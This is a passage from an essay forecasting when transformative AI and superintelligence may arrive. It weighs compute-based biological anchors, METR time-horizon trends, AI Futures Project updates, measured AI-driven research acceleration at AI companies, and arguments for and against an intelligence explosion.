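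Cotra said she spent less time on this input than on any other. It has a large effect because it compounds. Over ten years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by 14, while tripling every year multiplies it by 59,000. Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, in which AI speeds up its own development, had a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it in 2025, the median moved to 2030.

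That date still depends on the assumed requirement. In the table above, effective computation passed the one-second requirement around 2025, but no undisputed transformative AI appeared. A forecaster who gave that requirement a 20% chance of being enough should now move most of that probability to the larger requirements. The AI Futures Project has dropped the brain comparison. According to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, its model estimates the effective computation needed for an automated coder from the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete.

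### Does the brain tell us anything about the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, thinks it is a mistake to forecast AGI by extrapolating computer hardware. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that the arrival date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extend a graph of the first, but they have no graph of the other two, and ignorance of either is enough to ruin the forecast.

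Yudkowsky compares the argument with one about energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful, and he expects they use computation just as differently.

He also thinks such estimates tend to overstate the computation needed. Knowledge accumulates, so the method that can build AGI with the least computation in 2040 will probably be one that nobody knew in 2020. Around 2006, someone estimated that AGI would take about 10^43 operations, because evolution had used that many to produce the human brain. Researchers later succeeded with large networks trained by gradient descent, an older method that repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors and takes vastly less computation than repeating evolution. Yudkowsky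 doubts that a steady rate of improvement can represent such changes. If methods had doubled in efficiency every two or three years, a program using 2006 techniques could have played professional-level Go with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman replied that hardware deserves the most attention because it has changed the most. The number of researchers has grown by only a few orders of magnitude, while computing power for AI has grown by many. More computing power also lets people run more experiments, which helps them find better methods.

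Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, offered evidence from chess. With modern software, a player could have won the 1995 world computer championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. With modern hardware and the old software, it would have taken well under a thousandth. Hardware therefore did more than software to lower the cost of reaching the 1995 standard. Christiano added that software looks much more important for reaching the 2015 standard, because old programs gain little from modern hardware. Vanessa Kosoy similarly asked whether any amount of computing power would let a 1960s chatbot like Eliza compete with GPT-3.

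Mark Xu suggested that each method improves with more computing power up to some point and then nearly stops, and that a new method moves that point further out. This explanation fits both sides, because hardware can drive most of the measured progress, but only while researchers keep finding methods that can use it. They have done so since about 2010, which supports extrapolating for several years but is weaker support for extrapolating to 2076.

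Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends a more modest use of the model. He agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute-force method it describes, but argues that once brute force is affordable, somebody will probably have succeeded by that method or a cheaper one. The model projects that there will be enough computing power by 2060 for the largest training runs that seem necessary, so Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He gives a 50% probability for that date, but can sympathise with anything from 25% to 75%.

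Such an upper limit holds only if brute force would work at all. Yudkowsky suspected that networks like GPT-3 would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level, however large they became. So far this looks wrong, since Alexander finds that the link between computation and performance has mostly held. Alexander also credits Yudkowsky with a better argument, that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find faster ones first.

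A discovery in 2022 exposed a further weakness in basing the network's size on the brain's. Researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been training networks that were too large on too little data, so the same amount of computation could produce a better system. In Cotra's model, this finding raised the cost of transformative AI, because a brain-sized network now seemed to need more data. A commenter on Cotra's update found it strange that a more efficient way to train networks should lead to a later date. The finding should not delay the date, because developers can still train networks the old way, and a smaller network may turn out to be enough.

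Yudkowsky is right that the brain's computing power can't determine when AI will arrive. A forecaster can still reasonably base a wide probability distribution on it, especially to test a claim that AI is centuries away. Such a claim now requires either that human-level AI needs vastly more computation than a brain uses, or that researchers will fail for centuries to find software for machines that are already fast enough.

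### Why growth will probably slow

Physical computation for the largest training runs has been growing about 3.6-fold a year. Chips give perhaps 30% more computation per dollar each year, so most of the growth comes from spending. If spending accounted for all the rest, it would have to rise about 2.8-fold a year. A training run that costs $1 billion now would then cost almost $30 trillion in ten years, about the size of the American economy. The present rate cannot last until 2036. Longer training runs help only for a while, because a run that starts later with better chips and methods can overtake a very long one.

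Electricity sets a similar limit. The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. If a run used 8 gigawatts in 2030 and demand then doubled every year, it would reach 512 gigawatts in 2036, roughly the average combined output of all power stations in the United States. Chip output is also hard to raise quickly, because factories take years to build and manufacturers need enough specialised memory and packaging for the processors.

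Data could become scarce before any of these. One commenter on Cotra's update compared the 22 trillion examples in her median case with an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of public text. Developers can add video, audio and practice tasks, so data is probably a less strict limit than electricity. Governments could also slow growth deliberately, which Cotra's model does not cover. Another commenter pointed out that chip factories are easy to regulate because they cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide.

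Slower growth in computing power would probably also slow the improvement of methods, since researchers need computing power for their experiments. The effect on the annual hazard can be large. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how much effective computation transformative AI requires, and spreads an 80% probability evenly over the next twenty factors of ten, leaving 20% for the possibility that nothing in this range is enough. Each factor of ten then adds 4 percentage points.

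Effective computation has recently grown by about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) a year. In one scenario, it keeps that pace until the end of 2031, slows to half an order of magnitude a year until 2036, and then grows by only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which is what 26% annual improvements in both chips and methods would provide.

| Growth in effective computation | By 2036 | By 2051 | By 2076 | By 3026 |
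|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at the recent rate | 40% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Slows as described | 30% | 42% | 62% | 80% |

With the slowdown, the annual chance that transformative AI arrives, if it has not already, averages about 3.5% until 2036 and 1.2% over the following fifteen years. The chance is higher in the next decade because developers will try many more levels of computation then than in the decade after. If transformative AI has not arrived by the late 2030s, a forecaster should not expect the probability of its arrival to keep accumulating at the same pace.

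Cotra's 2022 forecast has the same shape. Her figures imply an annual hazard of about 6% from 2036 to 2040 and 2% in the 2040s. When a reader questioned the sudden drop, Cotra replied that the spending boom could not last indefinitely and that companies would find it hard to keep raising budgets quickly in the 2040s or 2050s. The reader agreed but said that nobody can be sure the slowdown will come around 2040, and that allowing for other dates makes the decline more gradual. Since then, spending has grown and methods have improved fast enough that the hazard may peak earlier than she assumed.

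### From hardware to the three horizons

Straight lines between the published dates give these probabilities of transformative AI:

| Forecast | By 2051 | By 2076 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 48% | 65% |
| Karnofsky | 35% | 57% |
| Cotra, 2022 | About 61% | Not given |

The 2022 forecast included a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2026. Removing that lowers the 2051 figure from 61% to (61 − 10)/90, or about 57%. All these figures should be somewhat lower for superintelligence, which may take longer to develop.

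Hardware evidence is most useful for the 2051 forecast. In the slowdown example, the speed of growth changes the 2051 probability by 38 percentage points, the 2076 probability by 18 and the 3026 probability not at all. By 2076 the result depends less on the present boom and more on whether researchers have found new methods, which forecasters cannot predict from a graph of computing power.

Computing power is hardly an obstacle to superintelligence by 3026. Exponential growth must eventually end, as Bostrom notes, because a given volume and amount of energy can hold only so much information. But even if effective computation grew by only 26% a year from now on, it would take about 160 years to reach 10^45 FLOP, Alexander's figure for repeating the whole of animal evolution. Human-level intelligence is also physically possible on 20 watts, since the brain runs on that much power.

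## Extrapolating the measured progress of AI systems

A forecaster can measure what AI systems do and extend the trend, instead of comparing computers with brains. Ordinary tests are little help. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, AI systems soon get nearly full marks on each new test, and nobody can compare those scores with scores on the harder test that replaces it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, put very different tests on one scale by measuring how long people take to do each task.

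### What a time horizon measures

A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, using mainly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. For most of them, METR pays skilled people to attempt the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve can be written as

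p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/H)^b)

When t equals H, the probability of success is one half. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI systems usually finish several times faster. The probability is an average over tasks of that length, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

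The horizon of the best systems has grown exponentially, doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but growth has been faster since 2024. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, while many forecasters assume about four months.

### From a horizon to a date

To get a date, the forecaster chooses a horizon T that would amount to the milestone of interest, counts the doublings between the present horizon H and T, and multiplies by the doubling time d:

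waiting time = d × log2(T/H)

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. A work-year of about 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, which is log2(125), or about seven, doublings away. Those doublings would take a little over two years at four months each, ending in 2028, or about four years at seven months each, ending in 2030.

A forecaster might require longer projects or greater reliability. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the same model's 80% horizon at four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. In the formula above, that ratio corresponds to b = 1, which makes the 99% horizon 16/99 hours, or about ten minutes. If horizons at every level of reliability double at the same rate, the dates are as follows:

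| Required horizon | Doublings | Date at four months each | Date at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year, 50% success | 7.0 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Three work-years, 50% success | 8.6 | 2029 | 2031 |
| A hundred work-years, 50% success | 13.6 | 2030 | 2034 |
| One work-year, 80% success | 9.0 | 2029 | 2031 |
| One work-year, 99% success | 13.6 | 2030 | 2034 |

Raising the threshold a hundredfold delays the date by only two to four years, because growth is exponential. Every date in the table is well before 2051, so the 25-year probability depends much less on the threshold than on whether the doublings continue.

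The threshold matters more when someone is predicting a milestone in the next few years. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower threshold removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. He had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which takes more than a year off the forecast over nine doublings.

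*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People can work on a project for decades, so an AI with every human skill might have an infinite horizon, and the doublings would have to speed up to reach it in a finite time. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting at four months, infinitely many doublings would take 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months, and the horizon would become infinite in 2029. But for models released up to March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data much better than an accelerating curve of this general kind.

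None of these thresholds amounts to superintelligence. The scale measures tasks by how long they take people, so it can't assign a length to a task that no person could ever complete. The calculation estimates when AI will be able to do long software projects, and the forecaster has to judge separately how far beyond that superintelligence is.

### Why the longest measurements are unreliable

METR warned in May that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. The journalist Timothy Lee explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that METR needs some tasks the system can do and some it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended. METR's estimate was 12 hours,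 with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. This uncertainty is a serious problem for a forecast of 2028 but a minor one for a forecast of 2051.

Equal multiples of the time horizon also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that AI systems have little more trouble with 30-minute tasks than with two-minute ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Lee's figures, the best models' horizon rose from four minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024. That rise covered most of the easy range, so growth in those years looks more impressive than it was. But the easy range does not explain the faster growth since then. The horizon rose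 from 40 minutes to 12 hours with Opus 4.6 in the next 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. Even if the true figure for Opus 4.6 was five hours, the doubling time was about five months.

When a set of tasks becomes too easy, forecasters can use an index that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, a doubling every four months would correspond to a rise of 15 points a year. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This conversion assumes the relationship between index and horizon still holds beyond the range where METR measured both.

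METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities involved in AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

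### The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo gave the AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A company that no longer needed human researchers would hardly need human programmers, so the new forecasts imply that an automated coder will probably arrive by the end of 2027 too.

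The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several simpler trends, including the speed-up that staff report and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do, and got dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the trends rely on data from the same company and some rely on employees' estimates of their own productivity.

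Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November, and the forecasters reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong. Outsiders can't check the evidence properly because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much".

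The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The AI Futures dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. That assumption could fail. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown. A delay of two or three years would make the 2027 forecast wrong but barely change the probability for 2051.

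### Are the tests realistic?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but rejects how METR turns them into a graph. He thinks human working time is a strange measure of how hard a task is for a machine. For example, a person can count the letters in "strawberry" in seconds, but language models have gotten it wrong. His objection to the 50% success standard also seems reasonable, since an employee who failed half of all assignments would probably be fired.

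METR replies to the second objection that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate, so a stricter standard delays the date without changing the trend. This is a good reply for 80% reliability. METR expects a similar trend at 99% but has not measured it, because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short. A forecaster who thinks superintelligence requires near-perfect reliability is therefore relying on an untested extrapolation.

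Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that it timed too few people, chosen in a biased way. A computer can score the tasks, which involve no other people or AI systems and seldom penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges these limits and has found that AI does worse on messier tasks. The objection about the people does less damage to the trend. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but moved the doubling time by less than 10%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also distort the doubling time.

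Naam has the best evidence that the tests overstate what AI can do. He uses records of real work inside AI companies, where agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates of these 80% horizons based on the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

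OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could handle at that level of success had roughly doubled or more in seven months. Naam may still be right about the period since June, and about high reliability, where progress seems slower.

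Even from a starting point of 16 minutes, AI systems would have plenty of time to reach a work-year at 80% success before 2051. That would take about 13 doublings, which would end in 2031 if each took four months and in 2039 if each took a year. The doublings would continue past 2051 only if each took about two years or more. Naam's figures are a strong objection to forecasts of superintelligence in 2027, but they substantially lower the 25-year credence only if real-world progress stays very slow.

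Naam also doubts that AI has sped up progress as much as some forecasters believe. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi admits that one can see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress in the public record alone. The case for acceleration depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. Including them, METR estimates that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the change. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause it. The 2051 forecast does not depend on who is right, because the doubling times in the table are already short enough without further acceleration.

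### Will present methods run out?

LeCun thinks language models are the wrong path to human-level intelligence, however well they do on tests. He argues that a system trained mainly on text does not learn how the physical world works, and that people need this knowledge to plan and to learn new skills quickly.

METR's November results give this view some support. Much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that succeed. This method works well on tasks where a computer can check the answer at once, but it is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a new research direction, because people may not know for years whether the choice was good. A superintelligence would have to be excellent at both kinds of task.

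AI is also progressing outside programming. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other tasks, including self-driving and operating a computer, though with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, so AI may be years behind in some fields while still improving quickly. Even if LeCun is right about language models, superintelligence may not be far off, because researchers have until 2051 to find a better method. His argument therefore counts more heavily against superintelligence by 2030 than by 2051.

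Ord expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts that growth in the time horizon will slow in 2026 or 2027, based on how companies train their models. The horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has recently grown about tenfold a year. Companies at first used little computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount very quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their total computing power, it can grow only about as fast as the total.

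If the horizon keeps doubling every four months until the end of 2027 and then returns to the old rate of doubling every seven months, it reaches a work-year in early 2029, only about half a year later than without the slowdown. The forecaster who makes this argument still gives a median of three years to AGI. A slowdown would have to be much more severe to change the 2051 forecast greatly.

Past data cannot rule out such a slowdown. METR says it has seen no sign of the growth levelling off, but the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, and small changes in the data produce very different estimates of where the curve will flatten. A forecaster has to judge from other evidence, such as the cost of computing power, whether progress will stall before AI reaches human level.

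### How far the trend should move each credence

Suppose a forecaster considers two cases. If the trend holds, AI can do year-long projects by the early 2030s, which leaves about twenty years before 2051 for the remaining steps. The forecaster then gives superintelligence a 90% chance of arriving by 2051 and a 95% chance by 2076. If the trend breaks, researchers need new methods, and the chances are 20% by 2051 and 45% by 2076. These four percentages are only illustrative.

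| Probability that the trend holds | By 2051 | By 2076 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 60% |
| 60% | 62% | 75% |

Evidence that doubles the forecaster's confidence in the trend raises the 2051 credence by 21 percentage points and the 2076 credence by 15. The effect on 2076 is smaller because researchers would still have fifty years to find another approach if the trend broke. If the trend holds, superintelligence will probably arrive before 2051, so the following 25 years add only 5 points, compared with 25 if it breaks. Forecasters can't estimate the 25-point figure from a graph of progress up to 2026.

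The forecaster will probably learn fairly soon which case is true. Even with a seven-month doubling time and a requirement of 99% success, the extrapolation reaches a work-year in 2034. If AI systems still fail at most month-long projects by then, the forecaster should put nearly all the weight on the second case. The probability of superintelligence by 2051 would then fall below 20%, because eight of the 25 years would have passed.

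## Getting from human-level AI to superintelligence

Most of the probabilities so far are for human-level AI, so a forecaster still has to allow for the delay before superintelligence, which is also uncertain. The forecaster takes each possible arrival date for human-level AI, finds the chance that superintelligence follows in the years left before the horizon, and averages the results. If P(h) is the probability that human-level AI arrives in year h, and D is the delay in years, the probability of superintelligence by year t is

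P(t) = Σ P(h) × P(D ≤ t − h)

where Σ means adding the terms for every year h up to t. The formula assumes that the delay does not depend on when human-level AI arrives.

### What experts expect

In their 2012–13 survey, Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents to assume that human-level machines would exist at some point, and to estimate the probability that machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within a given time. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports median answers of 10% within two years and 75% within thirty.

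The respondents disagreed widely about how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median probability that it would follow within thirty years was 90% among the 72 of 170 respondents who had attended conferences on AGI, and 50% among the 29 who came from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors.

AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2016. The philosopher David Thorstad reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that its median respondent also gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI. More than half gave a probability above 40% to a weak form of the argument that AI will speed up its own development.

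The delay between human-level AI and superintelligence can change the forecast greatly. Suppose human-level AI has a 30% chance of arriving in year 5, a 30% chance in year 15 and a 20% chance in year 40, with the remaining 20% falling after year 50 or never. The median answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey give superintelligence a 10% chance of following within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty. We can draw straight lines from zero through these two points and hold the chance at 75% after that.

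If human-level AI arrives in year 5, superintelligence has 20 years to follow before the 25-year horizon, and the curve gives it a 52% chance. If human-level AI arrives in year 15, ten years remain and the chance is 29%. The probability of superintelligence within 25 years is therefore

(0.30 × 52%) + (0.30 × 29%) = 24%

By year 50, both of the earlier arrivals have had more than thirty years and count at 75%, while the year-40 arrival has had ten years and counts at 29%. The total is (0.60 × 75%) + (0.20 × 29%), or 51%. Other delays give these results for the same human-level forecast:

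| Delay after human-level AI | Within 25 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Most-cited authors (5% in two years, 50% in thirty) | 16% | 34% |
| All respondents (10% and 75%) | 24% | 51% |
| AGI conference participants (15% and 90%) | 30% | 61% |
| One year | 60% | 80% |

Two people who agree about human-level AI could therefore give superintelligence by 2051 probabilities of 16% and 60%. The curve also doesn't cover the 25% of cases in which superintelligence takes more than thirty years, and it would be a mistake to treat all of them as "never" in a forecast for 3026.

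Müller and Bostrom's thirty-year delay probably starts too early for most of the forecasts in the previous sections. It starts with a machine that matches a typical person in most professions, which is less capable than one that can do nearly all cognitive work, so some of the thirty years would pass before human-level AI arrived. The delay may also end too early, because it ends with superhuman performance in most professions, while superintelligence requires it in nearly every cognitive field.

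### Why the delay could be short

I. J. Good gave the classic argument in the 1960s. He observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every person at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be what he called an "intelligence explosion".

Good's argument starts with a machine that is already superintelligent, so it leaves open how long it would take to get there from human level. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers offered a version that starts with human-level AI. He argued that if people build such AI by a method they can improve, they can use the improved method to build AI somewhat beyond human level. That AI will be better than people at designing AI, so it can design a still more intelligent system. The argument depends on each gain in intelligence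 bringing at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers allowed that a disaster or deliberate prevention could interrupt the process.

Software is also easy to copy. Training a human researcher takes decades, but a company with an AI system that can do the job can run as many copies as its computers allow. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. Those agents can't yet replace researchers, but if they could, the company's research effort would grow enormously and very quickly.

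The delay could be short even without such feedback, because AI's abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science but have trouble counting the objects in a picture. If AI stays uneven, it will reach human level in every ability only when its weakest ones catch up. By then it may be far better than the best people at many other things.

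### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad thinks the case for an intelligence explosion is weak, though he does not dispute that machines may approach human intelligence. He points out how fast intelligence would then have to grow. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

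Growth that looks unstoppable can slow down. A 1960 model fitted to the accelerating growth of the world's population predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations later projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion.

One reason to expect AI progress to slow is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more money and people into the work. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the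 easy discoveries have already been made.

Bottlenecks are the other main reason. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit but leaves the last tenth unchanged, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. In AI research, that last tenth might be a training run that takes three months no matter who designs it. Pistillo and colleagues use the same arithmetic to argue that companies will hurry to automate the remaining tasks. If the part that AI can't speed up shrinks from a tenth to a hundredth, the maximum speedup rises from ten times to a hundred. The arithmetic therefore supports Thorstad only if some important tasks remain hard to automate for a long time.

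Thorstad's objections are most convincing against an intelligence explosion that makes AI thousands of times more intelligent than humans. Superintelligence, as defined here, requires less than that. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. Someone who accepts his whole argument could still expect ordinary progress to produce superintelligence ten or twenty years after human-level AI.

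### When progress sustains itself

Both sides accept that better AI will help with research. They disagree about whether each gain in capability leads to research gains large enough to produce another gain of the same size. Suppose a 1% rise in AI capability raises useful research effort by s%, and a 1% rise in total research effort eventually raises capability by r%. An initial gain of 1% then leads to a further gain of r × s per cent, which leads to another, and so on. As long as r × s is below 1, these gains add up to a finite total:

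total gain = initial gain × 1/(1 − r × s)

If r × s is 0.5, the feedback doubles the initial gain, and if it is 0.8, the gain is multiplied by five. Once growth has settled into a steady pattern, progress in these cases is also two or five times as fast as it would be without the feedback. If r × s is 1 or more, each gain produces another at least as large, and progress sustains itself until something lowers r or s.

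Diminishing returns lower r, and bottlenecks lower s. Thorstad's semiconductor example suggests that r can be high even when ideas are getting harder to find. If chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity, so r was about 5. A feedback loop with that r would sustain itself if s were above 0.2. But nobody knows whether r is as high for AI, and doubling the number of transistors on a chip is not the same as doubling intelligence.

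The delay can be short even if progress never becomes self-sustaining. If r × s is 0.8, AI would advance five times as fast as it otherwise would, so twenty years of work would take four.

### What AI contributes to AI research now

The best estimate of the feedback comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Tom Cunningham and three colleagues spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed. This estimate is very uncertain, and they would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

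These figures give a rough value for r × s. If the speed of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI contributes 0.8 to the new speed of 2, so r × s is about 0.4. If the speed tripled, r × s is about 0.5. By this estimate, the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself, which would require a value of 1. The calculation assumes that equal rises in a test index are equal percentage gains in capability and that the speed of progress has settled. If the newest models have not yet had their full effect on research, the true value is higher. It will also rise as AI takes over more of the research.

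METR's estimate could be too high. It covers well-specified tasks with easily checked answers, where AI improves fastest. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different choices in the analysis give speed-ups from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from all developers gives 1.4x.

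OpenAI's own measurements show much less acceleration. Its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. Epoch AI estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. Progress at OpenAI may therefore be only about a sixth faster, even though its researchers use AI heavily.

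### Why heavy use need not mean fast progress

Staff at AI companies think AI makes them far more productive than these measurements suggest. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

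The amount of code AI writes is also a poor measure of research progress. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that code output can rise much more than research progress does, though this is his personal view and some colleagues dispute it. Suppose researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and the code is useless without that work. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, they could at most double their useful output. In practice, they may use the faster coding to try ideas that were not worth testing before, so the amount of code grows much faster than the number of good ideas.

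AI's contribution also varies greatly by task. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded on their own 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. In interviews, OpenAI researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor. One thought people were still better at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident this would last.

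Computing power may be the hardest bottleneck to remove. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects computing power could become more important as other obstacles disappear. One researcher cited by Pistillo and colleagues estimated that a leading AI company would probably make less progress than it does today if it employed all the world's most brilliant people but had only a hundredth of its computing power. If so, a huge supply of artificial researchers would help much less than their number suggests. METR saw no sign that computing power, data or a shortage of better methods would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about these obstacles several times during the assessment and is not confident.

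### How close are companies to automating AI research?

Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research divide AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. They think companies are close to handing the work over to AI and are quickly handing over the reviewing. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and people read about 50. People still set the general direction of research and approve major decisions, such as whether to release a model.

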